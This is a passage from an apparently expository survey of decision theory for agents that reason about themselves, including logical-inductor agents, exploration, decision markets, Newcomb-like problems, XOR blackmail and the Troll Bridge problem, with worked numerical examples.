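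The result sets no limit on how long the learning takes. Garrabrant also shows only that the lower density of taking the $5 is at most ε. This means that the share of days on which the agent has taken the $5 keeps returning to roughly ε or less, but it could be higher in between.

The agents A_1, A_2, … can also be read as separate agents with growing computing power. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* (2018) uses this reading to explain how exploration could help an agent that faces the two notes only once. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 in the same situation and see the result of its choice, so simpler agents do most of the exploration it learns from. The post's author replied that this would not make the agent itself explore any less.

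### What exploration costs

An agent that keeps exploring eventually tries everything, including actions it cannot survive. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of trying a fatal action at each decision has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand decisions and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. The convergence result avoids this problem by assuming that each day's payoff is independent of what the agent did before.

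The post predicts that a capable agent would remove exploration from its own program. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent might see that it needs exploration or the chicken rule to reason about the actions it does not take. How the agent would respond to a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds no such proof. The proof-based chicken rule is much less dangerous than exploration, because a consistent agent never has to carry it out.

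Exploration also gives the agent information only about actions taken at random. Garrabrant considers this the larger problem. An action chosen by calculation may take longer than an explored one, and it may be easier for others to predict. Suppose the $10 note loses a dollar for every second the agent deliberates, while the $5 note keeps its value. Calculation takes seven seconds and exploration takes none, so the $10 note is worth $10 when the agent explores and $3 when it calculates. LICDT values the note at $10 and keeps choosing it, though it receives only $3. LIEDT would learn about the $3 while it was choosing the note, and switch to the $5 note. But it would then get new information about the $10 note only from exploration, which would make that note look attractive again.

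*Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers exploring on a schedule that others can predict, so that the agent learns what happens when it takes an action reliably. But the post notes that if the inductor can also predict which action is coming, its expectations for the other actions may again be undefined or inaccurate. One possible compromise is to let an early stage of the inductor explore, since that stage cannot predict what later stages can. However, *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) points out that the later stages can then predict which actions the agent will not take, so they have the original problem again.

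### Exploring less often

*Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, lets the frequency of exploration fall towards zero. The agent then loses almost nothing to exploration in the long run, provided that its actions have no lasting effects. But the frequency must not fall too fast. If the agent explores with probability 2^(−n) on day n, the expected number of explorations over all time is

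1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

and a rich enough trader can pay for all of them. With probability 1/n, the sum grows without limit, although slowly: about 14 explorations in the first million days, compared with 10,000 at a constant 1%.

Even 1/n leaves a gap. Suppose the decisions on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are especially important. A trader can undervalue the best action on those days only, when the chances of exploration are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. The post closes this gap by giving every efficiently computable infinite set of days S a positive weight w(S), with the weights adding up to 1. On day n, the agent explores with probability

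Σ w(S) / k, summed over the sets S that contain n,

where n is the kth day in S. If the powers of 2 have weight 0.1, the agent explores on day 1,024, the tenth of them, with a probability of at least 0.1 / 10 = 1%, about ten times the 1/n rate. The total probability still falls to zero, but its sum over the days in any one set is infinite, so no trader can afford to distort prices on all of them.

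Proving that the agent explores enough is harder when results arrive late. The obvious proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores on day n". If the agent stopped exploring, this trader's income would grow without limit. But as *A difficulty with density-zero exploration* (2018) explains, a trader that keeps selling before it learns the results may run up unlimited possible debts, while one that waits may sell too seldom to earn an unlimited amount. This objection was later withdrawn on the assumption that the results arrive within a delay that the trader can compute efficiently. Under that assumption, the trader gets its results in time on some set of days, and the agent explores often enough on that set.

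Less frequent exploration does not make fatal actions safe. If an agent tries one with probability 1/n on each day from day 2, its chance of avoiding it until day N is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/N) = 1/N,

which tends to zero. With probability 2^(−n), it has a 58% chance of avoiding it forever, but this is the schedule that a wealthy trader can outlast. For independent draws, the two aims conflict exactly, because the agent has a positive chance of never trying the action only if the probabilities have a finite sum, and bankrupting every such trader requires an infinite one.

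*Musings on Exploration* favors exploring only when the agent expects the information to be worth what it loses by exploring. The same reasoning justifies exploration in bandit problems, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls it a hack to explore in a one-shot problem merely to keep conditional expectations defined, and the post's author agrees.

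Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the $10 note pays $10, and that it otherwise pays nothing. Taking the note once instead of the $5 costs an expected $4.80. If the note turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra $5 on every later day, which is an expected gain of 10 cents a day. It should therefore try the note if more than 48 days remain. If the chance were one in 10,000, about 10,000 days would have to remain. The value of the information therefore depends on the agent's belief about the note, which may be spurious. The agents described above also cannot make this calculation, because they value each day's payoff separately.

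AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, explores to gain information, but its starting beliefs can stop it from exploring. The post cites work by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter in which such an agent starts with a strong belief that any departure from a certain sequence of actions leads to hell, so it follows the sequence forever and never tests the belief. The post expresses hope that early human guidance and later indirect evidence will expose most false dangers. For example, people can learn about the effects of a full nuclear arsenal from small tests in uninhabited areas. One commenter objects that some dangers may leave no such evidence. For instance, running a high-energy experiment might be the only way to find out whether it would destroy the universe.

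### Markets that refund bets on unchosen options

Economists met the same difficulty in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision maker runs one market for each option to forecast what would happen under it, chooses the option with the best forecast, and refunds all bets on the others. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

Refunds can reward dishonesty. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the forecast for B. If she pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and she can expect payment for correcting A's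 forecast.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honest forecasts uniquely best for an expert if and only if every option has a positive chance of being chosen. This condition is necessary because two experts might disagree only about an option that the manager will certainly reject. Any given report would then earn them both the same expected payment, so no payment rule could make each of them strictly prefer her own honest forecast. If every option has a positive chance, the manager can divide the payment for an option by its chance of selection. For an option with a 1% chance, an expert receives 100 times the usual payment if the manager selects it. The chance of selection then cancels out of her expected payment, so she gains nothing by influencing the choice. But as the smallest chance approaches zero, the manager's possible loss grows without limit.

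*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) avoids random choices by asking a single expert to recommend an action. An expert paid a tenth of the agent's takings would earn $1 from the $10 note and 50 cents from the $5, so she would recommend the $10. However, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that, when reports determine the decision, one can honestly elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action. The conditional rule also needs a value for the other note.

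In 2025, Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* renewed an objection, raised by others since at least 2015, that conditional prices show how outcomes are correlated with a decision, not what the decision causes. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Whichever coin has the higher market price will be flipped, and a share in it pays $1 if it lands heads. If traders learn B's type before the market closes, a share in B bought earlier at price x gains 1 − x if B always lands heads, and is refunded otherwise because A is flipped instead. The share is worth buying at any price below $1, so B costs more than A although it is less likely to land heads. Bolton Bailey ran such a market, and traders did bid B far above A.

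In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the example but attributes the bias to its timing, since the traders set a price before information arrives and the market decides afterward. He would hold a market just before each possible moment of decision, with "wait" as one of the options. He adds that prices conditional on random decisions also avoid the bias.

A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that traders can create the bias themselves. They might expect a market to approve a wasteful bronze bull only when the economy is strong. Approval then correlates with prosperity, which raises the bull's conditional price, so the market approves it. Making 5% of decisions at random barely helps, since approval chances of 90% in good times and 10% in bad times would only change to 88% and 12%. Settling bets only when the decision was random would let a company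 that wants a contract inflate its own price at little risk. If 1% of decisions are random and officials follow the market in 80% of the other cases, then by the essay's formula the company could stake up to about 158 times the contract's value and still break even.

These two designs correspond closely to LIEDT, whose prices reflect every day on which the agent takes an action, and LICDT, whose prices reflect only the days on which it explores that action. The objections matter less for the two notes. Traders in a logical inductor have no contracts to win outside the market, so a trader that persistently misprices an explored action loses its money. Taking the $10 note reveals nothing else about what the agent will earn, because the note always pays the same. The bias can return when an agent's choice is evidence about its circumstances.

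### Trembling without exploring

Taylor's conditional oracles keep every action possible without making the agent take bad ones. A conditional oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "given that program A returns 1, is the probability that program B returns 1 above or below p?" The programs may consult the oracle, so its answers must be accurate even when the programs' outputs depend on them. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is related to the theorem behind the logical inductor's prices, to prove that suitable oracles exist.

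Accuracy alone is not enough, because any answer counts as accurate when the condition has probability 0. The oracle could then tell an agent that never takes the $10 that the note is worthless. But this situation is unstable, because the oracle must answer correctly if the agent has any chance of taking the $10. Taylor therefore considers random mixtures that give every possible oracle positive probability. Different oracles lead the agent to different actions, so the agent takes each note with positive probability and both conditional values are correct. She accepts only oracles that are limits of such mixtures, and proves that with any of them the agent takes the $10 with probability 1.

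The idea resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, where players' strategies must still make sense if each player has a tiny chance of choosing an action by mistake. Here the mistakes occur only in the nearby cases that define the oracle, so the agent itself never explores. However, the approach depends on this oracle, which no ordinary program can replace. One commenter praised the result but was sceptical of basing a decision theory on a black box.

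Taylor's post also extends the method to three actions by splitting the agent into two parts. The first part either takes the first action or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two. Taylor later found that this can fail. Suppose the first action is worth 0 and the others are worth 1/2 and 1. In the nearby cases, the second part may choose the best action with a small probability δ, and in 60% of those cases the first part may take the action worth 0. Choosing the best action then has a conditional value of 0.4, so the second part prefers the action worth 1/2. It still does so in the limit, even though the probability that the first part takes the worthless action is only 0.6δ, which goes to 0.

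## Testing the rule against predictors

An agent can learn what the two notes pay by exploring, because their value does not depend on what anyone expected the agent to do. In other problems, somebody predicts the agent's action and sets the payoffs accordingly. Philosophers use these problems to distinguish the evidential rule from the causal one, which makes them a natural test for LIEDT and LICDT, which represent the two rules. LIEDT evaluates an action using all the days on which the agent takes it, while LICDT uses only the days on which the agent takes it to explore.

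Anything an agent observes, such as a letter, enters the deductive process before the agent chooses, so neither is updateless. The examples below keep ε = 0.05, so an agent with two actions explores each on about one day in forty.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a facility where a predictor examines a person and then shows her two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice she makes.

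Under the evidential rule, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × R and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − R) + $1,000, so she should take only the opaque box whenever R is above 0.5005. Under the causal rule, she should take both, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

Demski tried LIEDT on a small version with a $1 box and a $10 box. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent and fills the $10 box with probability p, the market's own price for "the agent takes one box". The agent can look up p as well. Because the agent explores, its conditional expectations become accurate:

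E_n(U_n | one box) approaches 10p

E_n(U_n | both boxes) approaches 10p + 1

Taking both boxes is worth $1 more whatever p is, so LIEDT learns to take both on every day it does not explore.

Suppose LIEDT starts with a habit of taking one box. Then p is 0.975, and it expects $9.75 on an ordinary day. On the rare days when it explores by taking both boxes, it expects $10.75. After learning this, it changes its habit, the market adjusts to the new habit, and p falls to 0.025. It now expects $1.25 on an ordinary day. It has no reason to change back, because it expects only $0.25 when it explores by taking one box. Its average payoff has fallen from about $9.78 a day to about $1.23.

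LICDT does the same, since the two formulas also hold on exploration days. But if the predictor knows the action even on exploration days, taking one box always yields $10 and taking both always yields $1. Both agents then take one box, even though LICDT is supposed to represent the causal rule.

In an intermediate case, the predictor knows the agent's action on a fraction q of days and uses the market price on the rest, and the agent can't tell which days are which. Taking one box is then worth 10q − 1 dollars more than taking both, so the agent takes one box if q is above 10%. The predictor must know something the agent doesn't, but it needn't be nearly perfect.

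A predictor's high overall success rate is not enough to make the agent take one box. Suppose a predictor always knows the agent's habitual choice but can never foresee an exploration. If the agent habitually takes one box, the predictor is right on 97.5% of days. But it is wrong every time the agent takes both, so the agent finds $11 on those days and learns to take both. Neal reports that in 1975 Isaac Levi distinguished a predictor's overall accuracy from its accuracy for each choice. Neal's statement of the problem requires the same accuracy for both choices. He also requires that, given the person's choice, nothing she knows while deliberating, including her own inclinations, should change the chance that the prediction is right. LIEDT violates this requirement because it can look up the market's forecast of its own action.

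Garrabrant gives a version with the two notes. The agent keeps the note it takes and also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability its own market gave to its taking the $5. A habit of taking the $5 would earn the agent a bonus of about $100 a day. But on any given day the $10 note is worth $5 more, so the exploring agent settles on the $10 and gives up nearly all of the bonus.

Not everyone would call this a failure. Neal argues that a real predictor would rely on statistical patterns, and that a person should take both boxes against it. He makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the person's thoughts, because she can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into the box. On this view, even the causal rule recommends taking one box. LIEDT and LICDT make much the same choices. They take both boxes against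 a predictor that knows no more than they do, and one box against a predictor that runs their program.

However, Neal's person chooses only once, and he stipulates that she has no wish to influence later predictions. LIEDT chooses every day, and its market learns from its past choices. A person in that position would have an ordinary causal reason to take one box today, because that makes the predictor more likely to fill the box tomorrow. LIEDT ignores this effect because it values each day's payoff separately, so Neal's argument does not justify the loss of more than $8 a day.

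### XOR blackmail

In XOR ("exclusive or") blackmail, a disaster that costs the agent 1 happens with probability 0.01. An AI researcher can foresee both the disaster and the agent's behaviour. She sends a letter demanding 0.5 if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay when it gets the letter, but not both. Paying neither prevents nor repairs the disaster.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
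|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | no letter, loses 1 | letter, loses 0.5 |
| Agent would refuse | letter, loses 1 | no letter, loses 0 |

Under the causal rule, the agent should refuse, because the disaster has either happened or not, and the payment is wasted in both cases. One would therefore expect LICDT to refuse. Under the evidential rule, the agent should pay, because once a letter has arrived, refusing is proof of a disaster.

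But LICDT learns to pay. It has read the letter, so it looks only at exploration days on which a letter came. When it explored paying on such a day, there was no disaster and it lost 0.5. When it explored refusing, there was a disaster and it lost 1. LIEDT makes the same comparison and also pays.

Exploration should have prevented this, as random assignment does in a drug trial. It does so over all exploration days, since the disaster happens 1% of the time whatever the agent is about to do. But the researcher sends letters only on days when payment and disaster don't coincide, which undoes the randomisation. The agent is like a doctor who runs a fair trial but sees only the records that a drug company chose to forward.

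An agent that pays loses 0.5 on the 99% of days when it receives a letter and 1 on the 1% of days when disaster strikes, for an average daily loss of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. An agent that refuses loses only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 a day on average. The agent that pays therefore loses about fifty times as much, even though paying is the better choice by its own conditional expectations each time a letter arrives.

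Demski also states without proof that both agents refuse a fallible blackmailer. This makes sense if the blackmailer knows only the agent's habit. When the habit is to pay, a letter means there is no disaster, so an exploratory refusal loses nothing and paying loses 0.5. When the habit is to refuse, a letter means there is a disaster, so refusing loses 1 and paying loses 1.5. Refusing is better by 0.5 in both cases.

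He later noticed that the agents can also escape a perfect blackmailer, but for a terrible reason. They avoid the blackmail only because they keep becoming too confident that they will give in. Suppose an agent explores by a chicken rule, which makes it take any action it considers less than 5% likely, and the disaster has a probability of 0.0001. If the agent paid on 1% of days, nearly all letters would arrive on those days. On opening a letter, it would be about 99% sure that it was going to pay, and the chicken rule would make it refuse. To keep its confidence at 95% or less, it can pay on at most 0.19% of days, so on most days the researcher foresees a refusal and sends nothing.

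This behaviour makes the agent lose the prize in Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, where the predictor rewards agents that would leave the small sum. If the agent kept seeing full boxes, it would become more than 95% sure that it leaves the small sum when the box is full. The chicken rule would then make it take both the box and the small sum. The predictor foresees this, so the agent sees only empty boxes after some finite number of full ones.

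### A prisoner's dilemma against an imitator

Garrabrant found the same weakness when an agent like LIEDT plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy the agent's move. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p, where p is the market's price for the agent cooperating. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2p to the agent and defecting is worth 2p + 1.

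If both players start out cooperating, p is 0.975. The imitator can't foresee when the agent will explore, so an explored defection usually meets cooperation and earns 2.95 on average, compared with 1.95 for cooperating. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the imitator learns to do the same. The agent ends up earning an average of about 1.03 a day when it could have kept earning 1.98, even though the imitator only ever tried to match it.

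The result would be different against an exact copy that uses the same inductor. The copy looks up the same prices, so it explores on the same days and in the same way. Each player earns 2 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and no other outcome occurs. The payoff then depends only on the agent's action, and the convergence result for exploring agents implies that LIEDT and LICDT both learn to cooperate.

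This cooperation would break down if the copy ran its own inductor with the traders listed in a different order. The copy would then explore on different days, so the agent's exploratory defections would usually meet cooperation, and the agent would learn to defect. Whether the agent cooperates with a near-copy can therefore depend on how they generate their random-looking choices, even though this has nothing to do with how similar their reasoning is.

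### Why self-knowledge removes the correlation

An agent facing the $1 and $10 boxes does not yet know its own habit. It thinks it is equally likely to be an agent that takes only the $10 box on 97.5% of days or one that does so on 2.5%. The predictor knows the habit and fills the $10 box if the agent usually takes only that box. Conditional on taking one box today, the agent is 97.5% likely to have the one-box habit, so taking one box is worth $9.75. Conditional on taking both, that probability is 2.5%, so taking both is worth $0.25 + $1 = $1.25, and the agent should take only the $10 box.

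If the agent learns that it has the one-box habit, the $10 is certainly in the box, so taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $11. If it learns that it has the two-box habit, the values are $0 and $1. Either way, it should take both. Today's action was evidence about the prediction only because it was evidence about the habit, so once the agent knows its habit, the action gives no further evidence about the prediction. In Demski's terms, the agent's policy screens off its action from the prediction.

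A logical inductor inevitably learns the agent's habit. Exploration then supplies examples of the agent departing from that habit while the prediction stays the same. Exploration was supposed to protect the agent from false beliefs about actions it doesn't take, and it does so here. The agent correctly believes that taking both boxes on any given day would have brought it $1 more, but acting on that belief leaves it poorer.

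Learning systems without logical uncertainty behave similarly. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learners, which choose actions by estimating how much reward each one brings. They proved that any policy such an agent converges to is ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy chooses is the best one given that the agent has that policy. Taking one box is not ratifiable against a predictor that knows only the agent's habit, because an agent known to take one box would get more by taking both.

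An agent can know its policy without knowing its action. In rock-paper-scissors against a friend who uses the same inductor, any lean towards rock gives the friend a reason to play paper, which gives the agent a reason to play something else. The agent ends up playing each move with probability one third, and it can't predict its next move any better than that. Knowing this policy screens off its move from the friend's prediction, so uncertainty about the move doesn't restore the correlation. For the conditional rule to favour one box in these problems, the agent has to be uncertain about its policy when it conditions, and giving every action a positive probability isn't enough to ensure that.

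### How nearly the two agents coincide

Demski argues that LIEDT and LICDT are reasonable implementations of the evidential and causal rules, though one could also conclude that they are bad ones. In Demski's view, people expect the rules to disagree because they give the two agents different information. In the usual story, the causal agent gets a diagram of the physical situation. If the evidential agent gets the same diagram, it may know everything that the predictor observed about it. In that case it learns nothing new about the prediction from its own action, so it is unclear whether it would take one box.

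He names three conditions under which he expects the two rules to agree:

- The agent knows its own policy, as an agent with a logical inductor comes to do.
- The agent treats anything that carries more information about its action than it has itself as an effect of that action. He calls this a law of logical causality.
- The environment treats explored actions and deliberate ones alike.

The second condition explains the odd behaviour of LICDT. A perfect predictor foresees exploratory actions as well as habitual ones, so in LICDT's experiments the contents of the box vary with its choice, just as they would if the choice were the cause. The disaster in XOR blackmail varies with the choice in the same way. If an agent assumes that its experiments are free of outside influence, it must count whatever varies with them as an effect.

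Once the agents have settled on an action, their values can differ only for that action, which LIEDT judges mostly by deliberate choices and LICDT by explored ones. Demski's third condition excludes problems where this difference matters. He calls a problem "fair" if the long-run probabilities of the actions determine the long-run value of each action, and that value is the same for explored and deliberate choices. He is not fully satisfied with this definition, partly because it uses the agent's own inductor to measure the probabilities.

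In a fair problem where small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the values, LIEDT and LICDT can each converge only to an equilibrium, a set of probabilities to which the agent's own behaviour is a best response. There can be several equilibria. Suppose an agent goes left or right and earns the probability that the market gave to its choice. If it usually goes left, left earns 0.975 and right earns 0.025, so it continues to favour left. If it usually goes right, it continues to favour right for the same reason. LIEDT might therefore settle on left and LICDT on right.

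Demski therefore makes only a weaker conjecture, that the two agents have the same set of possible end points when all possible inductors are considered. It covers problems of this continuous kind in which each day's payoff depends only on the action and on the probabilities that the agent's inductor gives to the actions. He did not prove this conjecture. He proved only that the agents agree when utility depends on the action alone, as with the two notes. He also had not yet carried out the formal analysis he planned for his broader claim, that the three conditions make the evidential and causal rules coincide.

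### Bayesian agents that predict their own actions

Recent work starts with agents that are uncertain which program they are running. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI called joint AIXI. It predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence, and judges an action by what it expects to observe conditional on taking it.

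This kind of prediction can fail even in a very simple world where each observation repeats the agent's last action, as when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on the pattern. No program can generate those sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. A standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic environment its theory covers. The underlying difficulty is that joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the hypotheses it considers, so none of them describes the agent correctly.

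Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, construct agents whose hypotheses do include worlds that contain agents like themselves. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, describes how both the agent and everything else behave. When the agent considers an action a after a history h, it changes the weight w of each universe λ according to how strongly that universe predicted the action:

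w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where ρ(a | h) is the agent's overall probability of taking a. It then values the action by what the reweighted universes predict. This is the conditional rule, and it has the same weakness: ρ(a | h) must not be zero. But the agent is asking what follows if the program it runs, whichever one that is, outputs a. In Kocurek's terms, it uses the easier reading of "my algorithm outputs a", because it never supposes that a known program does something impossible.

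Meulemans and colleagues show that these agents can learn to cooperate with copies of themselves. Two identical agents play many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns a prior probability of α that the opponent has the same policy, and 1 − α that the opponent's policy was drawn independently from the same pool.

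At first both may defect. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in all of the first k rounds. If the players are copies, only one policy has to have behaved this way, which has probability m_k. If they are independent, two policies have to, which has probability m_k². After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy is therefore

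q_k = α / (α + (1 − α) m_k).

The opponent's probability of cooperating is q_k higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects. This raises the agent's expected payoff by 2q_k, while cooperating itself lowers it by 1, so the agent cooperates once q_k is above one half.

For example, suppose α is 0.1, that 5% of the pool's weight belongs to policies that defect forever, and that half of the remaining weight drops out each round:

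| Rounds of mutual defection | m_k | q_k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.504 |

The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 0.04, q_k would never rise above 0.455, and the agents would defect forever. In general, they eventually cooperate if α is greater than m_∞ / (1 + m_∞), where m_∞ is the weight of the policies that never stop defecting. Here the threshold is about 0.048.

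Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. Evidence of similarity might also come from outside the game. For instance, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how often two language models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, but random answers on that benchmark agree about 34% of the time.

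These agents also learn to predict their own behaviour accurately, but they keep cooperating where LIEDT learned to defect against its imitator, because they never explore. In every universe that contains a copy of the agent, the copy defects whenever the agent does, and no experience contradicts this. The belief is correct when the opponent really is a copy. But suppose the opponent in the example is a simple program that defects four times and then cooperates whatever the agent does. The agent sees exactly what it would see with a copy, so it keeps cooperating for a payoff of 2 and never discovers that defecting would earn 3. Its belief that this opponent would defect whenever it does is a spurious counterfactual.

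In the limit, when the agent is certain to cooperate, someone must specify what it would expect if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues take the limit of a series of beliefs that give every action some probability. If the agent assigns the vanishing probability δ to both players defecting, defection appears to earn 1 and cooperation is the best response. If it assigns δ to defecting alone, defection appears to earn 3 and cooperation is not the best response. Both series converge to the same beliefs about what will happen, so those beliefs don't settle what the agent would expect if it defected. Popper functions also leave this open.

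An agent that reasons causally can also learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives probability α to a world in which the opponent copies its move, and whether it ends up cooperating depends on the same threshold. It falsely believes its choice causes the opponent's, but it acts much like the evidential agent. This resembles Demski's point about LICDT and perfect predictors.

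The agents in the general theory are uncomputable, and their accurate predictions of one another depend on a shared idealised oracle. The cooperative result also assumes that each agent knows the payoffs. When agents must also learn their rewards, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium under suitable beliefs about untaken actions. For example, an agent may treat a departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe, so it never changes its habits. They conclude that such agents need some form of active exploration, and that finding a safe form is still an open problem.

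## Testing the rule on the Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule and exploration both let an agent take an action for a reason other than judging it the best. Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem that penalises agents for doing this, and Demski wrote it up as *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it doesn't cross. A troll under the bridge has read the agent's source code. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. What counts as a bad reason depends on the kind of agent.

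### An agent that acts on proofs

An inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that crossing is a good idea. For an agent that acts on proofs in PA, the bad reason is therefore an inconsistency in PA:

```
U():
    if A() = stay: return 0
    if PA is inconsistent: return -10
    otherwise: return 10

A():
    for u = 10, then u = 0:
        if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = u": return cross
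        if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = u": return stay
    otherwise: return stay
```

Nobody could run these programs, because they depend on searching all possible proofs, but PA can still prove statements about them. This agent takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. In the Troll Bridge problem, let P be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10".

1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent crosses.
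2. By the text of A(), the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. From this, PA also proves the vacuous sentence "if A() = cross then U() = 10". The agent looks for that proof first and crosses if it exists. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent crosses as well, and is inconsistent.
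5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() returns −10.
6. So if P is provable, crossing pays −10, which is what P states. PA can follow all these steps, so it proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds this proof and a proof that staying yields 0. If PA is consistent, there is no proof that crossing yields more, so the agent stays.

Demski's version first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general. The argument still works here because P already begins with "if A() = cross", so one can move the supposition inside P, as above.

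The agent's refusal to cross is understandable. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and a consistent PA can't prove that it is, so an agent that needs proof can't establish that the bridge is safe. But we would expect such an agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if its choice could determine whether arithmetic is consistent.

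Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has the same structure without the troll. He wrote it to challenge Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones. If the agent searches only for proofs of up to n characters, PA can prove that crossing ends badly with a proof whose length grows only like log n. PA can also prove that crossing ends well, because running the agent shows that it stays, which makes the claim vacuously true. But that proof must be longer than n characters, because otherwise the agent would have found it and crossed. A rule that selects the counterfactual with the shorter proof therefore selects the one in which crossing ends badly.

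According to the post, the fault is in step 2, an inference from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but working out what would follow from crossing normally means holding the causes of the action fixed, as the causal rule does. The post notes that nobody yet has a good way to do the same for logical facts.

### A smoking lesion made of logic

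Philosophers have long used a similar case against the evidential rule. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. An agent that enjoys smoking seems to have every reason to smoke. Yet smoking is evidence of the lesion, so the evidential rule appears to forbid it. Demski compares the two problems point by point:

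| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | a lesion | inconsistent logic |
| Action it produces | smoking | crossing |
| Harm it also produces | cancer | an explosion |
| Advice that seems wrong | don't smoke | don't cross |

The proof-based agent behaves like an evidential one because it treats its action as an observation. It adds "A() = cross" to what it knows and works out what the world would then be like.

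*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a well-known defence of the evidential rule against the smoking lesion. An agent that notices its urge to smoke already has the evidence about the lesion, so its choice adds none and it may smoke. The same screening off led LIEDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This defence doesn't work in Troll Bridge, because an agent can't look inward and confirm that its logic is sound. Demski has defended the evidential rule in many other cases, but he says that those defences fail here, and he now thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion".

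### An agent that weighs probabilities

An agent that uses conditional expectations does not need proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks its logic is probably sound, it should be able to cross as a calculated risk. Demski tests this with an agent whose probabilities respect logic, so that it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It follows these instructions in order:

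- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if they are equal.

The first two lines are the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line. Let Q be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10" for this agent and this troll.

1. Suppose that Q is provable. The agent then gives Q probability 1, so it gives probability 0 to crossing and getting anything other than −10.
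2. If P(cross) is above 0, E[U | cross] is therefore exactly −10. This is where the proof forces the conditional expectation.
3. The text of U() shows that staying pays 0, so the agent does not cross because it expects more from crossing.
4. If it crosses at all, it must do so because P(cross) = 0.
5. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing pays −10.
6. So if Q is provable, Q is true. The agent's logic can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem Q is provable.
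7. Step 2 now applies without any supposition. The agent values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so it stays.

If the agent's logic is consistent, it cannot refute "A() = cross", so the first instruction never takes effect and the troll's condition is never met. The agent is still sure that crossing would meet that condition.

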